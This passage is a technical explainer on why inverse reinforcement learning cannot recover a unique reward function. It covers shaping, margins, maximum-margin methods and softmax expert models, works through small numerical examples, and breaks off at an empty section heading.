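# Non-identifiability of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning and how it is measured

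## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why can it not pin down one reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen to it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Biologists have used IRL to study animals. Engineers use it to copy skilled operators and to obtain rewards for tasks where people can demonstrate good performance but struggle to write a formula for it.

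Many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, and some of this ambiguity would remain even if the observer could watch forever. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Much of the theory of IRL is about describing the set of rewards consistent with the data, measuring it, and working out when its size matters.

### The pieces of the problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent moving through an environment step by step. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and an initial distribution gives the chance of starting in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

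A policy π is the agent's rule of conduct: for every state, the probability with which it takes each action. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. The return of that trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. J(π) is the average return of a policy π. A policy is optimal if, from every state, no other policy has a higher average return.

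A table with one reward per step becomes unmanageable in a large environment, so much of the literature assumes a linear reward, R = θ·φ. Here φ is a list of measured features, such as a driver's speed and distance to the car in front, and the reward weights θ set how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. The average return of a policy π is then also linear in the weights, J(π) = θ·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the average discounted total of each feature under π.

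The observer must also assume something about how reward turns into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model and write it as a function f from rewards to policies. The simplest model is exact optimality. Other models allow for mistakes, so the agent sometimes takes every action but takes good actions more often than bad ones. The rewards that fit the data under the chosen model form the feasible set, a term used by Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, among others. This set is {R : f(R) = π}, where π is the observed policy. Under exact optimality, several policies can tie for best, so the feasible set is usually defined as every R for which π is optimal.

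Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit him with already noticing that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP, and most later work starts from this definition. They considered two cases where the observer knows the whole policy, one with a table of rewards and one with a linear reward, and a more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. In all three, they found that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, which they called degeneracy.

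The simplest member of that set is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer sees. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of further experiments can rule this reward out. They also show why an algorithm cannot guarantee that it will detect the zero reward when it is the true one. An agent with zero reward everywhere may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with real preferences. An algorithm that always answers "zero" for the first agent would therefore also answer "zero" for the second, which is wrong.

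### An agent that always goes to B

Suppose a world has two states, A and B. At each step an agent chooses which state to be in next, and it earns r_A for arriving in A or r_B for arriving in B. Staying in a state counts as arriving again. An observer sees the agent always go to B and stay there.

No choice in this world closes off a later one, so the agent does best by picking the better-paying state every time. Its habit is therefore optimal exactly when r_B ≥ r_A, and that inequality is the whole feasible set. (In larger environments the same reasoning produces a list of linear inequalities.) Four of the rewards that fit, with γ = 0.9:

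| r_B | r_A | Return from always choosing B | Return from always choosing A | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | likes B |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | dislikes A |
| 5 | 4.9 | 50 | 49 | likes both, B slightly more |

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the difficulty with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B, or it may dislike A, and its behaviour gives no evidence for one motive over the other.

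The zero reward is in the table because the condition r_B ≥ r_A allows ties. If the observer also knew that the agent spreads its choices over all actions that tie for best, an agent that never goes to A could not be indifferent, so the condition would tighten to r_B > r_A. That would remove the zero reward but leave the other three rows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make an assumption of this kind in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* when they analyse optimal agents.

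### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the spread in the table is a matter of units. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies alone. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return, and again the ranking does not move. Amin and Singh compare the scale to the choice between dollars and cents, and the constant to background income that the agent gets for free. (The constant is only harmless if the process never stops. Where the agent can end an episode, a bonus for every step is a reason to keep going.)

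Their remedy is a normalisation, a convention that picks one representative from each family of equivalent rewards. They subtract the smallest reward and divide by the range, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In the two-state world, this turns each of the last three rows of the table into r_B = 1, r_A = 0. For planning in this world, "likes B" and "dislikes A" are the same reward with different zero points. Whether they really differ depends on whether there is a third thing to compare A and B with.

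Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. To see that this cannot change which policies are best, add up the extra terms along the first n steps of a trajectory:

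[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded on a finite set of states. This leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The difference depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount.

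Suppose r_B = 1, r_A = 0 and γ = 0.9, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The shaped reward is then 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 for moving from A to B, 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying in B, 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 for leaving B for A, and 0 for staying in A. The original agent is rewarded for every step it stays in B, while the shaped agent is rewarded only for entering, but both go to B and stay there.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the MDP, only shaping, positive scaling and combinations of the two are guaranteed to do so. An observer who knows the environment therefore also has to consider other reward changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the two-state world, for example, a penalty of 50 for moving from B to A, with all other rewards unchanged, leaves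 the agent's policy optimal, but no combination of scaling and shaping produces that penalty.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the special case of shaping in which Φ has the same value, −c/(1 − γ), in every state. If the reward may depend only on the state the agent arrives in, as in the table, this is the only kind of shaping still allowed. The shaped reward above breaks that restriction, since arriving in B earns 10 if the agent comes from A and 0 if it was already in B. The amount of ambiguity an observer faces therefore depends partly on which rewards the observer considers.

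The remaining source of ambiguity is the states the agent does not visit, rather than equivalent ways of writing a reward. Suppose the world has a third state, C, behind a door that stayed locked during all the observations. The reward r_C could not affect any return available to the agent, so −100, 0 and 100 all fit. If the door had been open and the agent had still gone to B, we could infer that r_C ≤ r_B, but r_C would have no lower limit. Skalse and colleagues make the same distinction in general. The reward of transitions that the agent cannot reach is entirely free. In states that an optimal agent could reach but does not visit, the reward can vary a great deal, but it cannot be so high that the agent would have gone there.

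C can also help distinguish "likes B" from "dislikes A". Suppose the observer knows that r_C = 0 and offers the agent only A and C. An agent that dislikes A must choose C, while one that likes B is indifferent. Seeing the agent choose A would therefore refute "dislikes A", but seeing it choose C would refute neither hypothesis, because an indifferent agent may also choose C.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability, which they regard as unavoidable and rather superficial, covers the zero reward and arbitrary scale and shift. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when a set of observations fails to separate two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, as with the locked door. An observer who can choose the environments can reduce it, and in some settings remove it. The distinction is clear because they consider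 only rewards for arriving in a state. When rewards can depend on more than that, shaping makes the distinction less clear, because it does not change the optimal behaviour under the discount factor in its formula but can change it if the agent starts to discount differently.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. Real observers have only samples of its behavior, and the uncertainty from having few samples is easy to confuse with the ambiguity described above.

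Suppose the agent in the two-state world is noisy and picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), a standard model of imperfect choice. If it picks B 70 per cent of the time, the gap r_B − r_A must be ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. An observer who has seen 100 choices, 70 of them B, can estimate the gap as between about 0.44 and 1.34 at 95 per cent confidence. This interval keeps narrowing as the observer sees more choices, and after 10,000 with the same share it is about 0.80 to 0.89.

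More observations cannot determine the level of the rewards, because r_B = 0.85, r_A = 0 and r_B = 100.85, r_A = 100 give the same probability for every choice the agent makes in this world. This is partial identifiability in the strict sense, which Skalse and Abate define in the limit of infinite data. If the true reward is R*, an ideal learner still ends up with some R for which f(R) = f(R*), and it could be any such R.

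"No amount of data" always means no amount of data from this source. A million more trips between A and B will not bound r_C, but a few trips with the door open would. Someone who responds to a wide feasible set by collecting more of the same demonstrations may be spending effort on the part of the uncertainty that was already shrinking.

### What the reward is for

Ambiguity in the reward matters only if rewards that fit the data equally well give different answers to the question at hand. Skalse and colleagues test for this as follows. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

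Non-identifiability matters little for imitating the agent in the same two-state world. Leaving ties aside, an imitator that optimizes any reward in the feasible set will go to B, even if that reward is very different from the agent's own. Skalse and Abate likewise say that, for imitation in general, the inferred preferences need not be the true ones as long as they help the imitator copy the behavior.

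Using the reward in a new setting is riskier. Both r_C = 100 and r_C = −100 fit the demonstrations, but once someone unlocks the door, the first sends the imitator into C and the second keeps it out. From this ambiguity, Lazzati and Metelli conclude that, without further information, the user needs a separate criterion for choosing which policy to deploy.

Non-identifiability is hardest to deal with when the observer wants to know what the agent wants. A psychologist watching a mouse run from one chamber to another may care whether it is seeking food or escaping a smell. These two explanations can differ only by a constant added to the reward, which makes no difference to someone who just wants to imitate the mouse but matters to the psychologist.

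## Which rewards fit when the expert is assumed optimal, or better by a margin?

For an agent that always goes to B, exact optimality required only one inequality, r_B ≥ r_A. A larger environment produces many inequalities, but each is still linear in the reward, so the feasible set is a cone with flat sides and its tip at the zero reward.

### One inequality for every action the expert passes up

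Suppose the expert follows a policy π that picks the action π(s) in state s. Let it deviate once, by taking some other action b in s, and then follow π again from the next step on. Write μ(s, b) for the average discounted total of each feature along the way, so that the deviation has a return of θ·μ(s, b). Sticking to π has a return of θ·μ(s, π(s)). If π is optimal, no such deviation pays, so

θ·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

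These inequalities are also sufficient because, by a standard result in dynamic programming, a policy is optimal if no single deviation improves on it. The observer therefore doesn't need to compare the expert's policy with every other policy. A world with 6 states and 4 actions has 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic policies but only 6 × 3 = 18 inequalities of this kind.

Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a cone, so if θ fits then 3θ does too, and if two weight vectors fit then so does their sum. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this cone the behavioural equivalence class of π. The name is slightly misleading, since the zero reward belongs to every such class.

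For a table of rewards, Ng and Russell had already put the condition in matrix form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let R be a column listing the reward for being in each state. Let P_π be the matrix whose rows give the chances of each next state under π, and P_a the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The values of the states under π satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Taking a once and then following π is worth R + γP_aV. Subtracting this from V and dropping the positive factor γ leaves

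(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality must hold in every row. In the two-state world, both rows work out to V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0, and V(B) − V(A) is just r_B − r_A. For a linear reward, R becomes Φθ, where Φ has one row of features per state.

Brown and Niekum work through a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell ends the episode, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. With γ = 0.9, the expert starts in the top right and goes the long way round, through the bottom row, to avoid the grey cell. The direct route earns θ_white + γθ_grey + γ²θ_white and the detour earns (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)θ_white. Since the expert prefers the detour,

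(1 + γ² + γ³)θ_white ≥ θ_grey, or 2.539 θ_white ≥ θ_grey.

The only other inequality that further restricts the rewards is θ_white ≤ 0, because an agent that received positive reward for white cells would delay finishing. So if the reward for a white cell is −1, the reward for a grey cell can be −2.539 or any lower number, even −1,000,000.

This is the cone for the whole policy. A demonstration covers only the states it passes through, so its cone is at least as large. Brown and Niekum show a demonstration from a different starting cell that establishes only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two weights could be equal. A demonstration starting in the top right would have produced the same cone as the whole policy.

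Brown and Niekum also state that any weights in the class are safe to optimise in the same environment, provided the reward is not the same in every state. This condition is slightly too weak. The weights θ_white = 0 and θ_grey = −1 satisfy both inequalities and reward the two kinds of cell differently, yet under them an agent can wander among the white cells forever and do as well as one that finishes. If the true weights are −1 and −3, the wandering agent's return is −10, while an expert starting in the bottom left corner gets −1.9. Such ties arise only on the boundary of the cone, because the expert's policy is the only optimal one where every inequality is strict.

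### Preference pairs give the same kind of inequality

An observer may have comparisons between outcomes instead of demonstrations. If φ⁺ lists the features of the preferred outcome and φ⁻ those of the rejected one, a person who compares without error must have θ·φ⁺ ≥ θ·φ⁻, or

θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) ≥ 0.

This is again a half-space with its boundary through the origin. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same form for corrections and emergency stops. For instance, they read a stop as a preference for staying in the state where the person halted the agent, rather than carrying on. Their generalised behavioural equivalence class is the intersection of all the half-spaces that a mixed set of feedback produces.

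Suppose a dispatcher judges delivery routes by the number of parcels delivered and the litres of fuel used. The dispatcher prefers 10 parcels for 4 litres to 8 parcels for 3 litres, and 6 parcels for 2 litres to 7 parcels for 5 litres. The feature differences are (2, 1) and (−1, −3), so

2θ_parcel + θ_fuel ≥ 0 and −θ_parcel − 3θ_fuel ≥ 0.

Apart from the zero reward, every solution makes fuel a cost and values a parcel at somewhere between 0.5 and 3 litres of fuel. In the plane of the two weights, this is a wedge with its tip at the origin. (How best to say how large such a wedge is turns out to be a question of its own.)

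### What a margin removes

A common way to get rid of the zero reward is to require the preferred outcome to win by some positive amount M, the margin:

θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) ≥ M.

The zero reward now fails, because its score difference is 0 on every pair. Rewards that only just explain the preferences still fit once they are scaled up. If θ satisfies all the original inequalities strictly, its smallest score difference m is positive, since there are finitely many pairs. Multiplying θ by M/m makes the smallest difference exactly M and leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, so they express the same trade-offs.

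A value of 2.9 litres per parcel is close to the dispatcher's limit of 3. The weights (2.9, −1) give score differences of 4.8 and 0.1, and the second falls short of a margin of 1. Scaling the weights to (29, −10) raises the differences to 48 and 1, which both meet the margin. A margin of 1 therefore removes the zero reward and the two edges of the wedge, at exactly 0.5 and 3 litres, but keeps every valuation in between. It sets only a minimum length for the weight vector in each direction, and any longer vector in the same direction also passes.

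The margin starts to rule out trade-offs once the observer also limits the length of θ. Suppose the dispatcher's weights have length at most 1. With M = 0.5, the value of a parcel must then lie between about 0.82 and 1.92 litres. With M = 1, only the weight vector (0.8, −0.6) is left, which values a parcel at 1.33 litres. The range narrowed because the observer assumed that the true reward separates these pairs by a large margin relative to its length, though the dispatcher supplied no new information. If the dispatcher values a parcel at 2.9 litres, that assumption is false.

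Margins also reveal contradictory preferences. Suppose the dispatcher prefers route X to route Y on Monday and Y to X on Tuesday. Without a margin, the inequalities force the two scores to be equal, and the zero reward still satisfies all of them. With a margin, no reward can satisfy both preferences.

### Choosing one reward

Most early methods needed a single reward for planning, so they added a rule for picking one. Ng and Russell used a linear program to find the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also penalised the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states, and increasing the penalty makes the reward simpler.

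Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the margin the centre of an algorithm. It needs the expert's average feature totals, μ_E, and starts from an arbitrary policy. Each round looks for weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t:

maximise t subject to θ·μ_E ≥ θ·μ(π_j) + t for every earlier policy π_j, and ‖θ‖ ≤ 1.

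A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same optimisation to find the widest gap between two groups of points. The algorithm then computes an optimal policy for the chosen weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when t drops to a tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features this takes at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

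At that point some mixture of the policies on the list, where a weighted draw at the start decides which one to follow, has feature totals μ̃ within ε of the expert's. For any weights of length at most 1,

|θ·μ̃ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The bound holds for every such reward, so it holds for the true one, whichever that is. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. The weights in each round are better understood as the direction in which the imitation currently falls furthest short of the expert, and by the end that gap is almost zero.

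The two-state world shows that such weights can reveal little about an agent's motives. If the features count arrivals in A and in B, and the starting policy always goes to A, the first round picks r_A = −0.71 and r_B = 0.71. The optimal policy for that reward always goes to B, which matches the expert, so the algorithm stops. The agent's behaviour gives no evidence that it likes B exactly as much as it dislikes A, as these weights would imply if read as motives. The weights are equal and opposite because, under the limit on length, this gives a larger margin than putting all the weight on one state.

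In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich extended the idea by requiring a larger margin over paths that differ more from the demonstration. They also allowed violations of the margin, with a penalty, so that a few inconsistent demonstrations do not leave the problem without a solution. The method favours shorter weight vectors. With a single fixed margin, this is equivalent to Abbeel and Ng's step, because maximising the margin at a fixed length and minimising the length at a fixed margin give the same direction.

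A selection rule makes the answer unique, but that answer depends partly on how the comparisons are scaled, even when the feasible set stays the same. Under the dispatcher's largest-margin weights, a parcel is worth 1.33 litres. Suppose the second comparison had covered two days instead of one, 12 parcels for 4 litres against 14 parcels for 10. The feature difference doubles to (−2, −6), which defines the same half-space as (−1, −3), so the same rewards fit. But the shortest weights with a margin of 1 are now (0.7, −0.4), which make a parcel worth 1.75 litres.

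### Why so many rewards share the same optimal policies

The inequalities determine which rewards fit an observed policy. Skalse and colleagues describe how two rewards that fit can differ by listing transformations. For each state and action, the shortfall is the return an agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. The table gives the shortfalls in the two-state world with γ = 0.9, for the reward r_B = 1, r_A = 0 and three altered versions of it.

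| Reward | Best return from A | Best return from B | Shortfall of choosing A when in A | Shortfall of choosing A when in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Shaped, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra penalty of 50 for moving from B to A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 51 |

Shaping changes the returns but not the shortfalls, and scaling multiplies every shortfall by the same number. Neither can turn shortfalls of 1 and 1 into 1 and 51, yet both sets give the same optimal policy, because that policy depends only on which shortfalls are zero.

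That freedom is what makes the set so large. To build a reward with a given set of optimal actions, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, choose any positive shortfall c(s, a) for each action that should not be optimal, set c to zero for the rest, and let

R(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] − c(s, a),

where E averages over the next state s′. Ψ is then the best achievable return from each state. Skalse and colleagues call any change from one such reward to another an optimality-preserving transformation. They prove that these transformations describe the ambiguity exactly: if the observer knows the whole set of optimal policies, or sees one policy that uses every optimal action, the rewards that fit are the ones these transformations can reach from the true reward, and no others.

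In the two-state world, a reward that depends on both state and action consists of four numbers, one for each combination. The recipe also has four free choices, two values of Ψ and two shortfalls, so the feasible set fills a four-dimensional region. Scaling and shaping allow only three free choices, one factor and two potentials. If the reward may depend only on the state of arrival, both shortfalls must equal r_B − r_A, and the extra freedom disappears.

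When the reward can also depend on the next state, chance creates further ambiguity. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 0 for reaching one and 10 for reaching the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for reaching either. Optimal behaviour depends only on the average, so an observer cannot tell these rewards apart. Skalse and Abate note that earlier analyses could not capture this ambiguity because they assumed simpler rewards.

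### Keeping the whole set

If every rule for selecting a reward adds something the data do not contain, an observer can choose not to select one. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues studied the whole class of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), and Metelli and co-authors made that set the thing to estimate in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their view, this avoids the ambiguity by postponing the choice of a reward. The user can then choose a reward for a particular purpose, or check whether a conclusion holds for every reward in the set.

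Postponing the choice of reward also keeps the useless rewards. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) restricts rewards to values between 0 and 1, which still allows the zero reward. The problem is worse when the data are incomplete. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) studies which rewards are certain to be feasible, whatever the unrecorded parts of the environment are like, when the observer has only a fixed set of recorded behaviour. If the recordings miss at least one state at every time step, only rewards of a trivial form are certain to be feasible. The paper concludes that the feasible set, as usually defined, is not an interesting target for learning in that setting.

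Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, face the same difficulty with several imperfect experts. Each expert has a declared limit on how far its return falls below the best possible, and the feasible set contains the rewards under which every expert stays within its limit. To check a reward r, they search for a function v on the states that satisfies v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a, and whose average over the starting states exceeds no expert's return by more than that expert's limit. This search is a linear program, and v has much the same role as Ψ above.

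Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. That excludes the zero reward but allows a constant reward, which in the two-state world is 0.25 for every pair. Every policy then has a return of 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, so every demonstrator is optimal and satisfies any limit. Adding demonstrators can rule out other rewards but never this one. A solver that receives only the feasibility constraints may well return it, depending on how it breaks ties.

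Kim and colleagues propose remedies that restore the margin. One requires a positive shortfall for every action that no demonstrator took in a given state. This excludes constant rewards, under which all shortfalls are zero, but the requirement can be wrong when a good action is missing from the data simply because nobody tried it. Another remedy uses outside knowledge that one demonstrator is better than another by at least some amount. They also propose selecting the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. A constant reward has a gap of zero, so it is not selected if any feasible reward ranks the demonstrators above the baseline.

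Whether an experiment can detect a degenerate reward depends on its metric. In their grid-world tests, Kim and colleagues measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible return under the learned reward. A constant reward gets a perfect score on this metric. Their language-model test is stricter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on demonstrations of arithmetic with software tools and counted how often it scored the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one. A constant reward would get 0.5 on this test. Their method averaged 0.702, while a method based on the maximum-entropy model of a noisy expert averaged 0.323.

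## Which rewards fit under the maximum-entropy model of a noisy expert?

An optimal expert that always goes to B shows only that r_B is at least r_A. If an expert goes to B 88 per cent of the time and to A the rest, its lapses also give information about the size of the gap between the rewards, because a larger gap would make them rarer. To use that information, the observer needs a model of how the gap affects the rate of lapses. The maximum-entropy model is a common choice, and it turns the inequalities that defined the feasible set into equations.

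### A bonus for randomness

In this model the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. At step t it earns

r(s_t, a_t) + αH(π(· | s_t)), where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s).

H is the entropy of the agent's choice. With two actions, H is 0 if the agent always picks the same one, 0.37 if it splits its choices 88/12, and 0.69 if it splits them evenly. The temperature α sets how much reward the agent will give up for more randomness.

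Suppose first that the agent makes a single decision, in which action a is worth x_a. It chooses probabilities q_a to maximise Σ_a q_a x_a + αH(q). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, which requires x_a − α log q_a to be the same number v for every action. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

q_a = exp(x_a/α) / Σ_b exp(x_b/α) and v = α log Σ_b exp(x_b/α).

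The first formula is the softmax rule, and v is the expected sum of reward and bonus. As α approaches zero, the agent becomes an optimal expert, and as α grows, its choices become closer to uniform. In an MDP, the value of an action includes the rewards and bonuses that follow it, so x_a = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], where v(s′) is the highest expected total from the next state onwards.

Economists derived the same formulas from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the agent never errs, but each option has a random extra payoff that the observer cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that these models give the same choice probabilities as the maximum-entropy model if the hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale. In that case, an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the expert randomises or responds to hidden payoffs.

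### One free number per state

The softmax rule implies α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s). Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Every reward that produces the policy π must have this form. Cao and colleagues prove that the converse also holds: for any choice of numbers v(s), one per state, the formula gives a reward for which π is the agent's best policy. To check this, substitute the formula into the equation for v:

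α log Σ_a exp((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)])/α) = α log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(v(s)/α) = v(s).

The chosen numbers satisfy the equation that defines the value function. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the chosen numbers are the value function, and the softmax rule then returns π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the policy giving only the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, rather than each separately.

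If two rewards fit, subtracting their formulas gives w(s) − γE[w(s′)], where w is the difference between their value functions. This is potential shaping with Φ = −w. So when α is known and rewards depend on the state and action, the rewards that fit differ only by shaping. If rewards can also depend on the next state, only their average over next states matters, as before. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving the shaping result for discrete choice models in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, where the reward can also take any value on any set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

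### The two-state world at 88 per cent

Let α = 1 and suppose the agent picks B with probability 0.88 from either state. If the reward depends only on the state of arrival, both states have the same value v, and the formula gives

r_B = log 0.88 + (1 − γ)v and r_A = log 0.12 + (1 − γ)v.

Subtracting removes v and leaves r_B − r_A = log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1.99. The rewards that fit therefore form a line, whereas the optimal-expert model allowed the whole half-plane r_B ≥ r_A. All six rewards below lie in that half-plane.

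| r_B | r_A | Predicted share of B, with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | −1 | 73% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 52% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 102 | 100 | 88% |

The zero reward no longer fits, because under it the agent would maximize its entropy bonus by choosing all actions equally often. The rewards in the last two rows differ only by a constant, which still cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

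If the reward may depend on both the current state and the action, two numbers can be chosen freely. One reward that fits gives 11 for moving from A to B, 1 for staying in B, −10 for moving from B to A and 0 for staying in A. It is the reward r_B = 2, r_A = 0 after shaping with Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = 0, and a noisy expert with this reward also chooses B 88 per cent of the time in each state. The extra penalty of 50 for leaving B made no difference to an optimal expert, but it would now be visible in the behaviour, because a noisy expert would almost never leave B.

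A noisy expert also visits more states, because it takes every action with some probability. Given enough time, it visits every state it can keep returning to. If the door to C were open, the expert would sometimes go there, and how often it did would show how r_C compares with r_A and r_B.

These results assume, as Cao and colleagues do, that the observer knows α. Choice probabilities depend only on r/α, so if α is unknown, the condition becomes r_B − r_A ≈ 1.99α for some positive α, and every reward with r_B > r_A fits again. This world has only one reward gap, so without α the observer can determine only the gap's sign.

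With more options, the expert's choice frequencies show the relative sizes of the gaps in reward. Suppose an agent picks three equally consequential options 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. In units of α, the gap between the first and second is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and the gap between the second and third is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10, so the second gap is about 1.6 times the first whatever α is. An optimal expert's choices would show only which option was best.

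### Two softmax experts

Papers sometimes treat two different softmax models of the expert as one. Skalse and colleagues distinguish them by the values to which the softmax is applied. The maximum-causal-entropy expert, described so far, uses values that account for its own later randomness and entropy bonuses. A Boltzmann-rational expert uses ordinary optimal values, as if it would act perfectly from the next step on.

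Suppose an agent chooses between a left room and a right room, then takes one of two actions there before the episode ends, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the left room both actions earn 0. In the right room one earns 0 and the other −100. The best return is 0 in either room, so the Boltzmann-rational expert goes left half the time. For the maximum-causal-entropy expert, the left room is worth log 2 = 0.69, because it can collect the full entropy bonus there without losing reward, while the right room is worth almost exactly 0. It therefore goes left with probability 2^0.9/(1 + 2^0.9), about 65 per cent. An observer who saw this and assumed the Boltzmann model would wrongly conclude that the move left itself earns 0.62 more than the move right.

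Skalse and colleagues prove that the two models leave the same kind of ambiguity. For the Boltzmann-rational expert, the fitting rewards are

r(s, a) = α log(π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

again with one free number per state. The only difference is the division by the probability of the most common action. In the two-state world that probability is 0.88 in both states, so the division adds a constant and the two feasible sets coincide. In the example with the rooms, the sets have no reward in common. Knowing the shape and size of the feasible set is therefore no help if the observer has picked the wrong softmax.

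A third formula, used in many papers, gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows that when transitions are random, sometimes no agent can produce this distribution. In its counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can't influence where it goes, so it chooses all actions with equal probability, yet the formula makes trajectories through the high-reward state much more likely. Any reward that depends only on the state would lead to the same choices here, so the expert's behavior can't distinguish between such rewards.

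### Restrictions that fix the free numbers

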